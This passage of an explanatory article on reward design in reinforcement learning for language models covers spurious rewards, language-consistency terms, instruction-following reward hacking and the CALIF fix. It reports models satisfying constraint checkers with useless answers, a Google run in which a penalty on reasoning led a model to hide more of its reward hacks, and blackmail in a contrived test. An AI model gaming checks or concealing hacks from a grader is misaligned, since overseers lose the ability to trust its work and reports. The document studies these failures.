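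The other route may be less repetition. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves, but less so in responses that contain code. Shao and colleagues tested a reward of 0 for any response that repeated a string more than ten times and 1 for any other. It raised both Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on MATH-500 and AMC, but did little for the other models or made them worse. The reward doesn't check answers or code, so at least one habit other than using code can raise the score.

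This makes the flat format result harder to explain. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit may never produce a box, so the format condition should also discourage repetition. It should also increase the share of responses with an answer that the program can parse, which was only 78.9% for the untrained model. Either change should help somewhat even without code. The push away from code may have done harm that hid this smaller gain, although running the missing control could still show otherwise.

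Memorization of test problems is another possible explanation. The gain from incorrect labels remained in full on MATH-500 but shrank on AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete far fewer problems from memory. Recall would produce that pattern, but so would a greater need for code on harder problems. The no-Python condition can't distinguish these two explanations, because a remembered solution may contain Python.

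### Code without the word

The experiment also assumes that a response without the string "python" contains no code. Shao and colleagues used this string to determine which responses could earn a reward and, in their other experiments, to measure code use. Training the model to avoid the string would lower that measure even if the model kept writing programs.

The paper's examples show how this could happen. In one response, the model introduces its program with "Let's implement this in Python to get the accurate result". The program defines a function, runs a loop and prints a number, none of which requires the word "Python". The model could write "Let's compute this" instead and keep the rest. Code blocks often carry a lower-case "python" label, but the label is optional. A plain string search is also case-sensitive, so a search for "python" would miss "using Python" unless the checker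 first converts the text to lower case.

Policies do make such small adjustments. Egashira and colleagues' models dropped `\[` from their responses when a verifier rejected it and kept doing the arithmetic. Whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B did something similar depends on how often its early rollouts contained code without the word, because GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes. Shao and colleagues report the accuracy of the compound runs but not how many responses still contained code.

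If the incorrect-label model kept writing programs without the label, its undiminished MATH-500 gain would no longer count against the code explanation. The format model's failure to improve would count against that explanation if it also kept writing such programs, because it would have gained nothing despite still using code.

A better measure would detect code itself, for example by searching for function definitions, import statements and assignments, or by checking whether a block of text parses as a program. The researchers could apply it to saved responses from the compound runs to see whether the models had changed their method or only their wording. For new runs, they could train on one detector and measure with another. They could also add a run that excludes an equally common word unrelated to code, because a joint condition reduces the number of rewarded responses whatever word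 it excludes, and that alone can change how training proceeds.

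## What added reward terms suppress and what they leave

The no-Python runs did not show whether the models had changed their method or only their wording. To judge a corrective reward term, researchers need to know whether the targeted feature became rarer, whether the underlying behaviour did too, and what the term made worse.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1

Rewards for accuracy and format do not depend on the language in which a model reasons. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning drifted into a mixture of languages, which made it hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

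$$R_{\text{lang}} = \frac{\text{words of reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of reasoning}}$$

The language reward is the share of a response's words that are in the target language, so a response with 900 of 1,000 words in that language earns 0.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports that the reward kept the reasoning in the language of the prompt but slightly lowered reasoning performance.

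The targeted feature is close to what DeepSeek wanted, because people can check reasoning more easily in a language they read. But the formula only counts words, so it can't distinguish reasoning from filler. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the same weakness in a draft of their own reward before training, while building a set of 28 attacks on it. The draft gave full marks to fluent text that contained no calculation, so they required the reasoning to contain an intermediate value that did not merely restate the answer.

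### Missing answer lines in a Greek model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted models to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek. They measured Greek letters as a share of all Greek and Latin letters in the reasoning, excluding code and LaTeX. None of the 5,156 responses that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave to Greek questions reached a 90% share. After supervised fine-tuning on Greek and English examples, 98% of responses did.

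Two defects remained, neither involving language mixing. Fallback is the share of responses in which the model never writes the final answer line the prompt requested. Leakage is the share in which the model writes the answer in the part of the output reserved for reasoning.

The researchers then trained four copies of the fine-tuned model with GRPO, using the same 2,000 prompts but different rewards. The basic reward combined giving a correct answer, including the requested answer line and finishing within the token limit. The last column of the table shows how often the model followed an instruction to reason in English about a Greek question.

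| Reward | Reasons in Greek | Fallback | Leakage | Obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 97.98% | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.06% | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% |
| Basic | 98.22% | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% |
| With a language-consistency term | 98.02% | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% |
| With a term for obeying language instructions | 98.27% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% |

The basic reward nearly eliminated both defects without a language-consistency term. Random rewards changed little, so the improvement depended on what the reward checked. The format term probably reduced fallback, since it checked for the missing line. None of the terms penalized leakage directly, and the experiment does not show which one reduced it, though the requirement for an intermediate value may have helped.

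The language term had almost nothing left to correct. If 2% of responses are in the wrong language and these are spread evenly, about 85% of groups of eight contain none, and the term has no effect in those groups. The copy trained with the term had more fallback than the copy trained with the basic reward, but each reward had only one run. In an earlier experiment with supervised fine-tuning, fallback ranged from 3% to 41% when only the random seed changed, so the difference is not good evidence that the language term increases fallback.

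A reward term for language consistency matters more when training would otherwise change the model's language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite a study of smaller models in which an accuracy-only reward drove language consistency to zero. Adding a language term restored consistency without lowering accuracy. Their own model had already learned from examples to reason in Greek, and a short training run did not undo this.

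It is less clear whether the model also became better at answering questions. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2% with the basic reward, but fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed had varied by as much as 7.7 points. The reward term for obeying instructions raised compliance by 9.1 points, short of the 15-point rise and 60% compliance that the researchers had required in advance to consider the behaviour trainable.

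### Five numbers instead of an answer

Requests to language models often include constraints that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a required word. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to meet such constraints. A prompt could contain several, and its reward was a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i$$

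Here $v_i$ is the checker's score for constraint $i$, $m_i$ is a multiplier, and $w_i$ is a weight. No term measures whether the response does what the user asked. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Models trained on this reward tend to prioritize the constraint over the recipe.

The table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family. IFEval tests types of constraints the model had trained on, and IFBench tests new ones. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare the overall quality of responses.

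| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The model learned a skill that carried over to unfamiliar constraints, but the judge rated its responses lower than before. Its GSM8K mathematics score fell by only about a point, so training did not damage every ability equally.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. Constraint satisfaction is the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the response meets, and response quality is a language model's 1-to-10 rating of how well the response answers the request. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when the request had no constraint, and scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers,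 the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This reply received full credit from the checker but scored 2.00 for quality.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint can rule out the best answer. To find out how much of the loss came from the reward, Yoon and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five constraints. They trained two of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, which made five settings in total. When trained on the checker's reward alone, the models satisfied more constraints, with the average rising from 26.98% to 44.93%. Quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

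### Preference scores, intent checks and trip wires

Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding to the reward a score from a preference model, a learned reward model like those used in RLHF. A response of five bare numbers would still pass the constraint check but get a low preference score, so a real answer that also met the constraint would receive more reward. But the policy may then learn to exploit the preference model.

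*IFDecorator* (2025) uses a module called IntentCheck to enforce the purpose of the instruction during training. It also uses trip wires, which are trap instructions designed to expose shortcuts. The trip wires only monitor the policy and don't affect its reward, so training doesn't directly teach the policy to avoid them. If developers rewarded the policy for passing the traps, it could learn to recognize them and keep taking shortcuts elsewhere.

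A preference model or an intent check adds computation, because another model has to score the rollouts. Yoon and colleagues developed a method called CALIF that avoids this by using the reference copy of the policy that training already keeps. The copy calculates how likely each response would be if the prompt contained only the request, without the constraints. For a request $x$ and a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the average log-likelihood is

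$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Five bare numbers are an unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so they score low. But rewarding likelihood directly taught the policy to repeat phrases, because repeated text is easy to predict.

CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the reference copy writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. Their log-likelihoods, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, are normally the lower and upper limits. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a response meets, its reward is

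$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response within the range that meets no constraints earns 0.

Suppose a user asks why tides occur and requires exactly five numbers. The table shows four possible responses, with GRPO's advantages in brackets.

| Response | Checker only | CALIF |
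|---|---|---|
| Five bare numbers, below the range | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.90) |
| Explanation with five numbers, in the range | 1 (+0.58) | 1.1 (+1.09) |
| Explanation without numbers, in the range | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Repeated phrase with five numbers, above the range | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.00) |

CALIF stops rewarding the repeated phrase but barely favours the explanation over the bare numbers. That preference can become much stronger once every response meets the constraint and none is above the range. If two of four responses then earn the bonus, they have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, because the size of the bonus, only 0.1, cancels out. The same cancellation can make a small format reward too strong, but here it helps by favouring proper answers.

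With CALIF, average constraint satisfaction rose 7.7 points to 34.64%, less than half the 18.0-point gain from training with the checker alone. Average quality was 4.59, slightly above its level before training. Some of the checker's additional gain may have come from responses that met the constraint without answering the request.

Yoon and colleagues also looked at prompts where the original model failed the constraint check and the trained model passed. Quality on these prompts fell by 2.05 points with the checker alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. This comparison may overstate CALIF's advantage, because each method was measured on its own set of newly passed prompts. CALIF passed fewer prompts overall, and the constraints in its newly passed prompts may have been easier to combine with a good answer.

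Better evidence comes from three other benchmarks that score instruction following with rubrics. Models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with the checker alone did so in 14. But CALIF assumes that the reference copy already answers requests well. If it doesn't, the likelihood range will favour poor answers.

### Limits on length

Optimizing an imperfect reward also often produces long responses, and Pan and colleagues list length bias among the main failures of reward design. Developers can penalize length or give no credit to responses over a limit. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding a reward for short responses almost eliminated overlong ones but lowered accuracy.

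A strict token limit can also prevent a model from learning the main task. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave a response no credit for correctness if it was still unfinished at the limit. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about 90% of responses, so the correctness term was almost always zero, and training improved only the format and how often responses finished within the limit. The researchers raised the limit to 1,536 tokens for the main experiment. The same limit is tighter in Greek than in English because these models' tokenizers use 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word in Greek.

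Removing text that looks unnecessary can also harm reasoning. In a separate test, the researchers applied a repetition penalty during generation, with no further training. It suppressed repetitive loops in both the original and the Greek fine-tuned model, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points for the original model and 9.7 points for the fine-tuned one. The researchers conclude that some of the fine-tuned model's repetition was part of its reasoning. A penalty in the reward could affect accuracy differently, because the policy could adapt to it during training.

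### Google's misplaced penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not produce any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

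During training, words about hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% measures vocabulary, not how many hacks the model mentioned. If hacks became 26% more common overall, the model openly mentioned only about a tenth fewer, while hacks it didn't mention became about four times as common.

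In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less, but not that it caused the extra hacking, which the ordinary reward may have encouraged anyway. The model could avoid the penalty by changing the words the grader saw without changing its solution.

### Removing the reward or changing the data

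A corrective term leaves the original reward in place, so the two can favour different behaviour throughout training. Removing the faulty reward avoids this conflict. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins after a comparison of responses to the same tasks identified it. Developers need that kind of evidence, and they must also be able to train without the reward. They still need the constraint checker, for instance, because it teaches the model to meet constraints, so they have to improve the check or add a term for what it misses.

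An added reward term can suppress a habit even if nobody knows where the habit came from. But the developer must be able to detect the habit itself, not just its usual wording, and at least some rollouts must avoid it.

Developers can filter training data for a habit when it enters through examples they can identify. This worked in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, where an exact check could find every cheat in the data, but most habits have no such check. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

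Blackmail and confusion about the date came largely from the teacher model, which had written the responses that Gemini learned to imitate. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's responses removed these traits, but dropping the same prompts did not. This may be because the new responses demonstrate better behaviour, whereas after deletion the old teacher's remaining responses can still pass on the traits. Engels and Nanda could not identify exactly which examples carried the traits after filtering. If the teacher learned its habit from a faulty reward, developers may therefore need to retrain it without that reward and have it write new examples.

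Adding good examples also helped in the Greek study. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B omitted the requested answer line in 70% of its responses to Greek questions. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with extra examples that ended with the correct line, equal to 2% of the data, the rate fell to 26%. The format reward cut Qwen's rate from 24% to 2.5%, but the two methods can't be compared directly because the models started at different rates. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that examples alone cannot eliminate leakage, because supervised fine-tuning shows the model good responses without penalizing bad ones.

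Correcting the reward does not by itself remove a habit the model already has. As in Egashira and colleagues' runs with alternating verifiers, a perfect judge of arithmetic does not reward the model for dropping a harmless trigger word.
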